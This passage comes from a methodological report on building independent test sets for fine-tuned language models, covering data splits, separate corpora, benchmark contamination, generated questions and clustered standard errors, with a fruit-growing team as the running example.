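As expected, the random split predicted the score accurately when the new words were also a random sample. When the new words were unusual, both splits overestimated the score, the random split by more. Liu and Dorr favour random splits mainly because models trained on them scored higher on new words and kept the same ranking slightly more often. The higher scores are a reason to train on varied data, but they don't make the random split's own score a better forecast. Liu and Dorr also limit their conclusion to this task. *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation* (2022) adds that adversarial splitting works only if the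 data can be separated into sufficiently different parts.

The two sides disagree mostly because they counted different things as new data. Søgaard and colleagues used other sources or later periods, while Liu and Dorr used words from the same dataset. The growers' questions are closer to the data Søgaard and colleagues used. Neither study supports splitting generated questions at random, because Liu and Dorr removed repeated words before they began, whereas generated questions would still contain repeated facts. A grouped split differs from both methods because it assigns whole groups at random without trying to make the test unusual.

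### What a grouped split leaves in place

Every group still comes from the same corpus. If a dozen people wrote the 500 articles, most of them will have articles in both training and test, and the model can learn their habits and favourite advice. The diary study shows how much a model can gain from knowing the author. The team could group by author, but an author who wrote 200 of the articles would make a very large group. All the groups would also still share a publisher's house style and the corpus's subject matter, such as the varieties and climate of English orchards.

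The same model also writes both the training and test questions, unless the team uses another model for the test questions. Even then, the test questions would be about the same kind of article.

An improvement on held-out documents from one corpus may not extend to other material. Deußer and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the answer-quality score on the held-out Abu Dhabi rulebooks for all three models they could adapt, but the improvement did not carry over to questions about Australian case law.

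## How is a test set built from a separate corpus?

The questions in a separate-corpus test come from documents outside the fruit-growing team's 500 articles, so the model gains little from learning what those articles share, such as a house style and an English climate. The team can also train on all 500 articles instead of setting some aside for testing.

Using a separate corpus does not by itself make the test independent. Two publishers can print the same press release, so the same text may appear in both corpora. The same generator may write both the training and test questions, giving them similar patterns. The test documents may also be in the base model's pretraining data.

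### Finding suitable documents

The documents should cover what the model's users will ask about. If growers in England, New Zealand and Washington State will use the model, the team needs material from all three, perhaps from government advisory services, growers' associations and research stations. A botany journal would be just as separate from the 500 articles, but growers seldom ask the kind of question it answers.

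**New documents.** The team can avoid documents in the base model's training data by using very recent ones. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) introduced TEMPORA-0325, a collection of 7,368 documents that appeared after 1 March 2025, including government, legal and medical texts, news and blogs. Training data that ended before that date cannot include these documents, but that of a base model trained in 2026 may well include them. A team therefore needs documents newer than its own base model's training data, and it should check that they don't just repeat older ones.

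**Invented documents.** For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid a company whose writers made up 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each, such as a report on a ransomware attack at an imaginary university. Other workers wrote five questions per document. They worked from an automatic summary, so about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document. These questions can test whether a model admits that it cannot find an answer. Each document took 60 to 90 minutes, and the workers' fees came to about 620 rupees.

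Invented documents do not suit a closed-book test, because a model's training data contains no facts about an imaginary orchard. Recent documents pose a milder version of this problem, since the training data also lacks the result of a trial that ended last month. The fruit-growing team's model answers closed-book, so the team should use its new documents to write questions about established practice, such as when to prune a plum tree, and leave out facts found only in those documents.

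**Altered documents.** In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed real passages. When a model seemed to answer a question from memory, they rewrote the passage to support a different answer, in one example replacing Dubai with Mars. Most models' scores then fell, by 30% for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The whole drop may not be due to models losing the ability to answer from memory. The researchers tried to pick the rewrites that clashed most with a model's existing knowledge, and a model that reads well may still do worse on an absurd passage. Scores fell less when the researchers substituted a random answer.

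An existing dataset from the same field saves the most work and often has human-written questions. It is also the most likely to overlap with the training data, because it may draw on the same sources as the training corpus and has usually been public for years.

### Blocking shared sources

Matching identifiers can show that training and test texts share a source even when the texts look different. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, trained models further on biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed and PubMed Central, two public archives. Two of their tests, PubMedQA and BioASQ, draw on the same literature. Each PubMedQA question comes from an article's title and its answer from the article's conclusion, so training on the article exposes a model to both.

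The researchers therefore made a blocklist of the source articles for both tests and removed every training document whose identifier was on it. Next, they removed any remaining document that shared 13 consecutive words with the text of a test item (its question, context and answer). Finally, they removed near-duplicates within the training pool.

| Filter | Documents removed | Share of the pool |
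|---|---|---|
| Identifier on the blocklist | 298,142 | 0.99% |
| 13 words shared with a test item | 412,905 | 1.37% |
| Near-duplicate of another training document | 96,318 | 0.32% |

The second filter removed more documents than the first, even though the blocked articles were already gone, so a blocklist alone would have left a lot of shared text. Some of the matches were probably harmless, such as standard descriptions of statistical methods. Neither filter would catch a second article that reports the same clinical trial in different words.

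Zhao and colleagues also used two tests, MedQA and MedMCQA, whose questions come from medical licensing and entrance exams instead of PubMed articles. With their method of choosing training data, Llama 3.1 8B gained 4.3 points on PubMedQA, 4.9 on MedQA and 4.1 on MedMCQA. If leftover overlap with PubMed articles had produced the gains, the gain on PubMedQA should have been clearly larger than the other two.

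The fruit-growing team can match documents across the two corpora by web address, book number, press-release number or trial name. If it has not yet trained the model, it can remove the matching documents from the training data, as Zhao and colleagues did, which keeps the test set representative. After training, it can only remove them from the test set. It should then run the text and fact checks from the earlier sections on both corpora together, because a growers' association may have reprinted one of the 500 articles under a new title and address.

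### Writing and verifying the questions

YourBench is also an open-source tool for generating a test from any collection of documents. It splits each document into chunks and gives each chunk, with a summary of the whole document, to several language models. The models write questions and answers and quote the text that supports each answer. The tool then scores how closely the quotations match the chunk, from 0 to 1, and drops any question whose average score is 0.85 or less. Finally, it groups questions with very similar embeddings, keeps one from each group, and weights that question in proportion to the group's size.

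The quotation check shows that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they support the answer. Twenty annotators therefore reviewed about 2,000 of the questions, with three ratings for each, and judged about 85% to be clear, sensible and answerable from the source. The percentage depended on which model wrote the questions. It was 96% for o3-mini, but that model's questions varied little in subject.

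Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, checked 120 question-answer pairs that a model had written from textbooks. In 111 of them, the question was sound and the answer was correct. In one of the others, the textbook said that chromium forms an oxide layer on steel, but the generated answer called the layer chromium oxide. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so an error rate of 7.5% limits even a perfect model to a score of about 92.5%. If the fruit-growing team has a few hundred test questions, an orchard adviser can check every answer against its source.

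YourBench gives a subject more weight if the generators produced many questions about it, whether or not users would ask about it often. If the team has a record of growers' real questions, it should base the weights on those instead.

Better still, the team can test the model on real questions. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) did this for a software company's product documentation in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* They took questions that people had typed into an internal chatbot, and an expert removed the irrelevant ones and corrected the chatbot's answers, leaving 94 question-answer pairs. The corrected answers may still resemble the chatbot's and favour similar models, which an expert can avoid by writing the answers from scratch.

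### Matching the difficulty and form of real questions

Real questions differ from generated ones even when both are about the same documents. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia (2026) compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook had written about a university faculty's information pages with 322 that students had supplied in a survey. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and drew on 53 sources, while the generated ones averaged 15.7 words and drew on 165. If the generated questions had been spread evenly over their sources, a random 322 of them would still have covered about 142, so the smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the difference in sources.

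Search systems that did well on the generated questions did substantially worse on the students' questions. The generated questions also led to the choice of a slower search method. In van Elburg and colleagues' study, too, systems that look up passages before answering did consistently worse on human questions. GPT-4o's questions were mostly more specific, and the top search result was often enough to answer them. Human questions were often vague and usually took more than one passage to answer.

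Careful review does not make generated questions as hard as human-written ones, because checking that a question is valid does not reveal whether it is too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA on negation and DROP on quantities. After many rounds of prompt revision, 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions met the original guidelines. The tests also include edited passages that check whether a model notices a small change. Language researchers generally preferred the generated edits to the human-written ones, but models scored lower on the human-written edits.

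Generated questions are not always easier. Shashidhar and colleagues used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to generate new questions for seven subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and models scored lower on these than on the originals. One possible reason is that a question about a detail of a passage is much harder to answer without the passage. Another is that the models had trained on some of the original MMLU questions.

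The team can compare its test questions with a sample of growers' questions by length, type of answer and the base model's score. Majurski and Matuszek found that models tended to do better on tests with longer questions, probably because the extra detail gives hints. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such wordy questions that every model scored close to 100%. If growers ask "when to thin plums", a test question shouldn't also mention the variety, the June fruit drop and the risk of broken branches.

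### When one generator writes both sets

If the team uses the same generator for the new documents as it did for its 500 articles, the model's familiarity with that generator's questions will still raise its score. That familiarity won't help the model answer growers' questions.

The closest evidence comes from models that took tests they had written themselves. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), each model wrote texts for translation and then graded the models' translations. Every model ranked itself first, although the other models' tests gave a different ranking. Both writing the texts and grading the translations contributed to this bias. The paper suggests that each model writes repetitive texts in its own style, which it can then translate more easily. *Silencer* (2025) reports the same kind of bias in tests of mathematics and language understanding.

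*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examined search systems from a 2023 competition, using 51 queries written by people, 18 generated by GPT-4 and 13 generated by an older model, T5. Systems generally scored higher on the generated queries, and those built on GPT models appeared to benefit most from GPT-4's queries and grades.

Their statistical analysis suggests that the grader affects scores more than the author of the queries does. On a measure of search quality from 0 to 1, using GPT-4 instead of people as the grader raised scores by 0.207, while having GPT-4 write the query raised them by 0.059. As a grader, GPT-4 slightly favoured GPT-based systems on one measure and did not clearly favour them on the other. The analysis did not test whether GPT-4's queries favour those systems, and 18 queries are too few to tell.

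Bommarito found no consistent sign of this bias when four models sorted the model-written documents in SHELF by subject. The models' accuracy on documents from their own model family ranged from 5.3 points lower to 2.7 points higher than their accuracy on the rest. A model's style may matter less for recognising a subject than for translating or answering in the same style.

None of these studies tests a model that another model's questions have trained, so the size of the effect for the fruit-growing team is unknown. The team can estimate it by having a second writer, either a person or an unrelated model, write questions about the same new documents. Let *b*₁ and *f*₁ be the scores of the base and fine-tuned models on the original generator's questions, and *b*₂ and *f*₂ their scores on the second writer's:

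*generator effect* = (*f*₁ − *b*₁) − (*f*₂ − *b*₂)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the score from 50% to 70% on the original generator's questions, but only from 40% to 52% on the second writer's. The gains are 20 and 12 points, so the generator effect is 8 points, and 12 points is the safer estimate of what growers will gain. Subtracting the base model's score on each set corrects only roughly for one set being harder than the other, because a model has less room to improve on easy questions.

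Using several generators makes the test set depend less on any one model's habits, but models from different companies can share habits, such as writing long, specific questions. SHELF can produce new documents after any base model's training data ends, but these model-written documents name their own subject about three times as often as passages from human-written books do. When Bommarito deleted words that gave away the subject, scores fell by about 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on the books. Bommarito notes that writing documents after a cutoff date makes them new but does not remove this kind of bias.

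### When generated tests agree with human-written ones

Generated tests are more reliable for ranking models than for predicting their scores. Majurski and Matuszek compared the two kinds of test on passages from 12 existing datasets, using 13 generators. The table shows two correlations for some of the generators. The first compares the models' scores on each dataset. The second compares their rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

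| Generator | Scores, multiple choice | Order, multiple choice | Scores, open-ended | Order, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five generators combined | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

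The choice of generator mattered a great deal, and the strongest model was not the best generator. Combining five generators worked well for multiple-choice questions, but Gemma 3 alone did much better on open-ended ones. Before relying on a generator, a team should try it on documents that already have human-written questions.

These correlations may overstate how closely the generated tests match the human-written ones, because a language model had rewritten nearly all the human questions to make sense without the passage and had added wrong options for the multiple-choice version. In the main results, that model was Llama 4 Maverick, which was also one of the best generators. The researchers report that rewriting with two other models made little difference. They also generated questions from open textbooks in six subjects and compared the scores with those on MMLU-Pro, a harder version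 of MMLU. The correlation was 0.78 for the models' scores and 0.83 for their ranking, although the questions covered different topics within each subject.

Averaging over many subjects improves the agreement. In Shashidhar and colleagues' copy of MMLU, the models' average scores were in the same order as on the original, though this rests on only seven data points. For individual models on individual subjects, the rank correlation was only 0.30, so the copy could have misled anyone who wanted to know which model was best at a single subject, such as astronomy.

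Bommarito's results also support using generated tests only to rank models. Models' scores on SHELF's subject tasks did not match their scores on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, or on real catalogue records, but their rankings were correlated (0.87 for the Gutenberg passages and 0.77 for the catalogue records).

Gill and colleagues found that even the ranking of models differed between the human and generated versions of their tests. In van Elburg and colleagues' study, generated questions ranked search settings well, such as how many passages to retrieve, but they did not reliably rank the language models that wrote the answers. In some cases they reversed the order that the human-written questions gave. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's questions differed too much from the human ones and that its style favoured some models. The study compared only four search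 settings and five language models, so two of them trading places in a ranking could change a correlation considerably.

The fruit-growing team could use a generated test to reject a model that scores far below the others. But the team needs questions from people to choose between two checkpoints with similar scores, or to tell growers how often the model will be right.

### What the base model has already read

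The base model may already have been trained on a corpus that the fine-tuning team has never used. For an open-book test, the team can check for this by giving the model the questions without the documents. In Fang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave the exact reference answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions without the passages, and to 27% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require several linked facts. Fang and colleagues regard these correct answers as signs of leakage. Some may instead come from general knowledge or lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, but a question the model can answer without the document doesn't test whether it can use the document.

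Monteiro and colleagues ran the same check on their invented documents, and the models did poorly without them. On TriviaQA, removing the text hardly lowered the models' scores, and the GPT models improved slightly.

The fruit-growing team wants its closed-book model to use whatever the base model learned about pruning and pests, so the team shouldn't discard every question that the base model can answer. But the test becomes misleading if the base model learned more about the test documents than about the topics growers will ask about. For example, a famous pruning guide that hundreds of websites have copied would inflate the scores of both the base model and the fine-tuned one. The team can reduce this risk by using lesser-known documents, including some published after the base model's training data ended. It should also report the base model's score beside the fine-tuned model's, so that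 readers don't credit fine-tuning with what the base model had already learned.

Public test sets are even riskier, because the base model may have trained on the questions and answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test set that were not in the prompt. One output reproduced a typing error from the original.

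The table shows the percentage of questions in each test set that the models reproduced in full. HumanEval tests programming, GSM8K tests school mathematics, OpenBookQA tests elementary science and GPQA tests advanced science. The last two columns give the average score over all 20 benchmarks, first scored as usual and then with every reproduced question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | GPQA | Average score | Average after marking down |
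|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 34.6 | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. Marking down the score penalizes ERNIE for some questions it could probably have solved without having read them. It also misses questions that ERNIE may have learned from but can't recite, because the count includes only word-for-word copies. A rate of zero therefore does not prove that the test set was absent from training.

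A team that fine-tunes ERNIE and tests it on GSM8K may therefore mistake recall from pretraining for skill at mathematics, even if it has carefully separated its own training data from the test. The team can run the same continuation test on its base model before choosing a public dataset.

### Freezing the test and keeping it private

The team should settle the questions, reference answers and grading rules, and store a dated copy of them, before it scores the fine-tuned model. If the team later finds a wrong reference answer, it should correct the answer and rescore every model. It should choose between models using a separate validation set drawn from the new corpus.

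A test set is hard to keep private because evaluating models through outside companies' services may leak it. Monteiro and colleagues divided their dataset into five parts to release gradually. They evaluated 18 models on the first part through such services, and then treated that part as possibly leaked, even before its public release in June 2024. They released the second part in December 2024 and scheduled the rest for release at two-month intervals until June 2025. This kept some parts unseen for another year, but base models trained since then may have all five in their training data.

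The fruit-growing team can use the same method by dividing its test questions into several parts and testing each major version of its model on a new part. It should run the fine-tuned model and any grading model on its own computers where it can. Questions generated with a commercial model have already passed through the provider's servers, so the safest questions are those that people wrote and never sent to an outside model.

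## What does a score on an independent test set show, and how precise is it?

Suppose the fruit-growing team's model scores 78% on held-out questions about its training articles but 55% on questions about a separate corpus from a growers' association. Leakage in the first test could explain the 23-point drop, but the association's questions might be harder, or its documents might cover other subjects in a different style. Some of the difference may also be chance, because each test contains only a sample of the questions the team could have asked.

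### One training run and three tests

The team can distinguish between the main explanations with a single training run by adding a separate corpus to the publisher's comparison of trained and withheld articles. It fine-tunes the model on questions about 450 articles and withholds the other 50, keeping related articles in the same group. It then tests both the base model and the fine-tuned model on new questions about the 450 training articles, questions about the 50 withheld articles, and questions about the separate corpus.

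The team should use the same generator, prompts, filters and grader for all three tests, so that little differs between them except the documents. It should also keep any new question that happens to reword a training question, because the test on training articles has to reproduce the leakage of a random split. These are invented results, in percent:

| Test questions about | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain |
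|---|---|---|---|
| Training articles | 40 | 78 | 38 |
| Withheld articles | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Separate corpus | 36 | 55 | 19 |

The model gained 18 points more on questions from the training articles than on questions from the withheld ones. The base model scored the same on both sets, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. Training on the tested articles probably produced the extra 18 points, which are inflation if the team wants to predict performance on new articles. The comparison does not show whether the model recalled particular question-answer pairs or learned the articles' facts. If the two sets of articles share facts, the gap understates the effect of training on the tested articles.

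The fine-tuned model scores 5 points lower on the separate corpus than on the withheld articles, but its gain over the base model is only 1 point smaller. The base model also scores 4 points lower on the separate corpus, so fine-tuning did not cause that part of the drop. The association's documents may cover harder subjects, its questions may be less clear, or the base model's pretraining data may have included less about these topics. We can't separate these causes using the base model's scores. The remaining 1-point drop might come from the model learning something that helps only with this publisher's articles, such as English harvest dates, but it could easily be chance.

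The fall of 23 points therefore consists of 18 from training on the tested articles, 4 from questions that were harder for the base model too, and 1 from a smaller gain on the new corpus. Other patterns of gains would point to other causes:

| Training articles | Withheld articles | Separate corpus | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 20 | 19 | The old score was inflated, but about half the gain carries over |
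| 38 | 37 | 19 | The model learned regularities of this corpus, more than particular articles |
| 38 | 37 | 36 | The model improved generally, and the old test showed little inflation |
| 38 | 3 | 2 | The model learned its training articles and almost nothing else |

Scores on the last two tests can differ substantially. The Hebrew script classifier, for example, scored 54% on withheld manuscripts but 39% on a separate set.

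These gains correct only roughly for difficulty, because a model with a high starting score has less room to improve. All three gains may also come partly from familiarity with the test's format. The team can reduce this effect by showing the base model a few solved examples in the prompt.

A gain over the base model also includes every other effect of fine-tuning. In the smaller-dose experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, Qwen3 improved by 17.7 points on murder mysteries from the unseen half of MuSR after training on data with semantic duplicates, and by 7.8 points after training on data without duplicates. Comparing the contaminated model only with the base model would have attributed all 17.7 points to the duplicates.

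The team should also state which training data the withheld articles are absent from. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a check found 6,992 supposedly unseen rows of text in data the model had been trained on earlier. The researchers stopped treating measurements on those rows as clean evidence of generalisation, but kept results from other test sets that the overlap did not affect.

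### New test sets for old benchmarks

Two replication studies show how a new test can confirm an old score or expose a problem with it. The models are obsolete, but the methods remain useful. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made four new test sets for the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. They suspected that years of competition on one test had led researchers to choose models that suited it in particular.

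Miller et al. (2020) followed the original SQuAD procedure closely, using much of the same software and similar instructions and pay for the people who wrote the questions. One new test set used Wikipedia articles from the same list as the original, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The researchers scored more than 100 models, then answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. The table shows the average fall in F1 from the original SQuAD questions.

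| Source of new questions | Fall for models | Fall for people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The models did almost as well on the new Wikipedia questions as on the original ones, and people's scores fell too, which is evidence against the suspicion. The same models then lost 14 to 17 points on Reddit and Amazon text. A team that had tested only on Amazon reviews could have blamed leakage for a drop caused by the change of source.

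Human scores show that the Reddit and Amazon questions were still answerable, but questions that are easy for people can be hard for models. Miller and colleagues compared answer types, sentence structure and the reasoning required, but none of these explained much of the fall in model scores. XLNet, the best model on the original test, lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times questions but 40 exact-match points. It was probably finding roughly the right words but including too many or too few.

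Comparing scores on two test sets also exposed direct leakage. Three models scored much higher on SQuAD's public development set than on its hidden test set, and their developers had trained them on the development set.

The second study found more signs of contamination. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, without help from language models, to match GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. They called the new set GSM1k.

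They checked in several ways that the two sets were equally hard:

- They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.
- People who had to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Other people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.
- Two older language models, whose training data came from before GSM8K's release, scored about the same on both sets. These were weak models, however, and a model that solves few problems of either kind reveals little about their relative difficulty.

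Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse, whatever its size, while the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. The new problems were, if anything, slightly easier for people, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the lower scores.

Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But the relationship was loose. One of the models whose scores dropped most gave the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models showed almost no drop even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to GSM8K or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores. Either practice can raise a score even if no test question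 enters the training data.

A model that scored lower on the new problems could still solve problems it had not memorised. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. The strongest models may have lost little because they could solve the problems without having memorised them. The earlier formula for inflation predicts a small loss when *b*, the score without help, is high.

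Later work confirms that scores can fall sharply on a new corpus without leakage. Bommarito trained a simple word-frequency classifier to identify the subject of texts from SHELF, Project Gutenberg and a set of library catalogue records. The classifier had no pretraining, so it could not have been trained on the test texts earlier. With 3,016 documents per corpus, a classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.81 on SHELF but 0.23 on Gutenberg passages. A classifier trained and tested on Gutenberg scored 0.51. About half of the fall was therefore because Gutenberg is harder to classify, and the rest was because what the classifier learned from SHELF did not carry over.

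The model-written text in SHELF is only part of the reason for the poor transfer. The classifier trained on Gutenberg scored 0.21 on the catalogue records, although people wrote both.

Rewording an old test takes less work than writing a new one, but the result is harder to interpret. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports that two models scored lower on science questions after a language model reworded them. The models may have memorised the originals, or they may be sensitive to wording even in questions that weren't in their training data. The rewording could also have made some questions less clear.

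### Control benchmarks

A control benchmark tests a related ability that the training data does not cover. If the main score rises and the control score does not, the gain is probably narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues, who used such controls in their experiments, recommend reporting one from the same field with every benchmark.

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes a small GPT-2 model that was deliberately contaminated by training on nine of the tests in HELM Lite, a public collection of benchmarks, and then tested on the one left out. The paper concludes that a model can score well on a leaderboard through exposure to selected tests, without generalising in any meaningful way.

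A more formal method, ConStat, checks whether a model scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on a reference benchmark would suggest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, notes that ConStat needs a defensible reference and that its statistical result does not establish a cause. The same limits apply to simpler comparisons with a control.

The fruit-growing team might use an existing exam on vegetable growing as a control. If the model improves on fruit but not on vegetables, it may have learned a lot about fruit that doesn't apply to vegetables, which is fine for fruit growers. An unchanged vegetable score is therefore weaker evidence of leakage than a difference between scores on questions from training articles and questions from withheld ones. If the vegetable score also rises, the model may have learned something about plants in general, or only how to answer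 exam questions.

If the base model already scores 98% on a control, the score can hardly rise, so the control is as uninformative as one on which the model is guessing. General benchmarks used to check for damage to other abilities cannot replace a control, because a stable score on them is weak evidence about whether the main gain is narrow.

### Why documents count as well as questions

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of 500 test questions. If the questions were independent, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, would be:

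*SE* = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 1.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. But suppose the team generated ten questions from each of 50 articles. A model may answer all ten questions about an article on storing pears correctly and miss most of the questions about an article on grafting. Ten answers about one article then provide less information than one answer about each of ten articles.

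The intraclass correlation, written *ρ*, measures this similarity. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

*ρ* = *variance between documents* / (*variance between documents* + *variance within documents*)

If *ρ* is 0, knowing which document a question came from does not help to predict whether the model gets it right. If *ρ* is 1, the model gets all the questions about a document right or all of them wrong. With *m* questions per document, the variance of the score is larger than for independent questions by a factor called the design effect:

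*design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With ten questions per document and a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 500 questions therefore give the same precision as 500 / 2.8, or about 179, independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, from 1.8 to 3.0 points, and the confidence interval becomes 74% to 86%.

The next table keeps the score at 80% and *ρ* at 0.2 but changes the number of documents.

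| Documents | Questions per document | Total questions | Effective questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 278 | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 179 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 46 | 5.9 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 | 2.1 points |

Finding 50 more documents makes the score much more precise. Generating ten more questions from each of the original 50 barely helps, because 50 documents with a *ρ* of 0.2 can never give more precision than 50 / 0.2 = 250 independent questions, however many questions are generated from them.

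The formula can also be used to plan the size of a test set. According to Anglin's tables, a team that expects a score of 80% and wants a margin of 5 points either way needs 245 independent questions. With a design effect of 2.8, it needs 686 questions, or ten from each of 69 documents.

**Clustered standard errors.** The team doesn't have to estimate *ρ* to get a standard error. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it directly from groups of related questions, or clusters. For each document, the team subtracts the overall score from every mark and adds up the differences. It then squares these document totals, adds them together, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions:

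*SE*(clustered) = (1/*n*) √( Σ over documents of [Σ over its questions of (*mark* − *score*)]² )

Suppose a test has four questions on each of five documents, and a model gets every question right on four documents and every question wrong on the fifth, so it scores 80%. Treating the 20 questions as independent gives a standard error of 8.9 points. The clustered formula gives 17.9 points, the same as for five independent questions, because the model got either all or none of each document's questions right.

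Evan Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the ordinary one was 0.44, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

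A mixed-effects model is an alternative that estimates a separate random adjustment for each document. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that it gives the same correction as the clustered formula when questions are equally correlated in every document. When only some documents have highly repetitive questions, the clustered formula measures the variance directly, while the mixed-effects model uses an average across documents. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does such calculations and reads the output of common evaluation software.

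Clustered formulas tend to underestimate uncertainty when there are few clusters, which here are documents. Anglin recommends correcting for this with the *t* distribution. With ten documents, that means multiplying the standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the third-to-last example in the table above, this widens the margin from 11.5 to 13.3 points.

The right cluster may be larger than a document. If five articles report one trial, the model may get the questions about all five right or wrong together, so the team should cluster questions by the same groups of related articles it used to split the corpus. Some questions also belong to several documents. Bommarito tested models on 4,000 pairs of documents, and each document could appear in several pairs. Bommarito therefore resampled documents at random, included every pair containing a chosen document, and measured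 how much the score varied.

The choice of documents adds less uncertainty if the score describes only a fixed collection. If the publisher wants to know how its chatbot does on its 500 articles and tests it on all of them, the choice adds none. If it tests a random 250, the variance from choosing documents is half what it would be if the score were also meant to cover other articles.

### A hundred problems from ten templates

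In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (November 2026), Qiu measured how much the choice of sources can affect a test score. The study used GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K questions into templates and creates variants of each by changing details such as names and numbers. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answered every problem many times. Qiu then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and recorded how much the score varied.

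"Coverage" in the table is the share of supposed 95% confidence intervals that contained the model's score on the full set of problems. The ordinary interval is calculated as if the problems were independent, and the template interval is calculated by resampling whole templates within each test.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template interval |
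|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

All these tests had 100 problems and about the same average score. With only ten templates, the ordinary interval was wrong about half the time, because its width stayed at about 13.5 points while the real variation more than tripled. Resampling templates helped, but ten were too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

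The model tended to get all variants of a template right or all of them wrong, with a *ρ* of about 0.74. With a *ρ* this high, going from five variants per template to ten reduces the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. Qiu found much weaker clustering in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where *ρ* was typically about 0.03. Even there, 40 tasks from two projects gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random.

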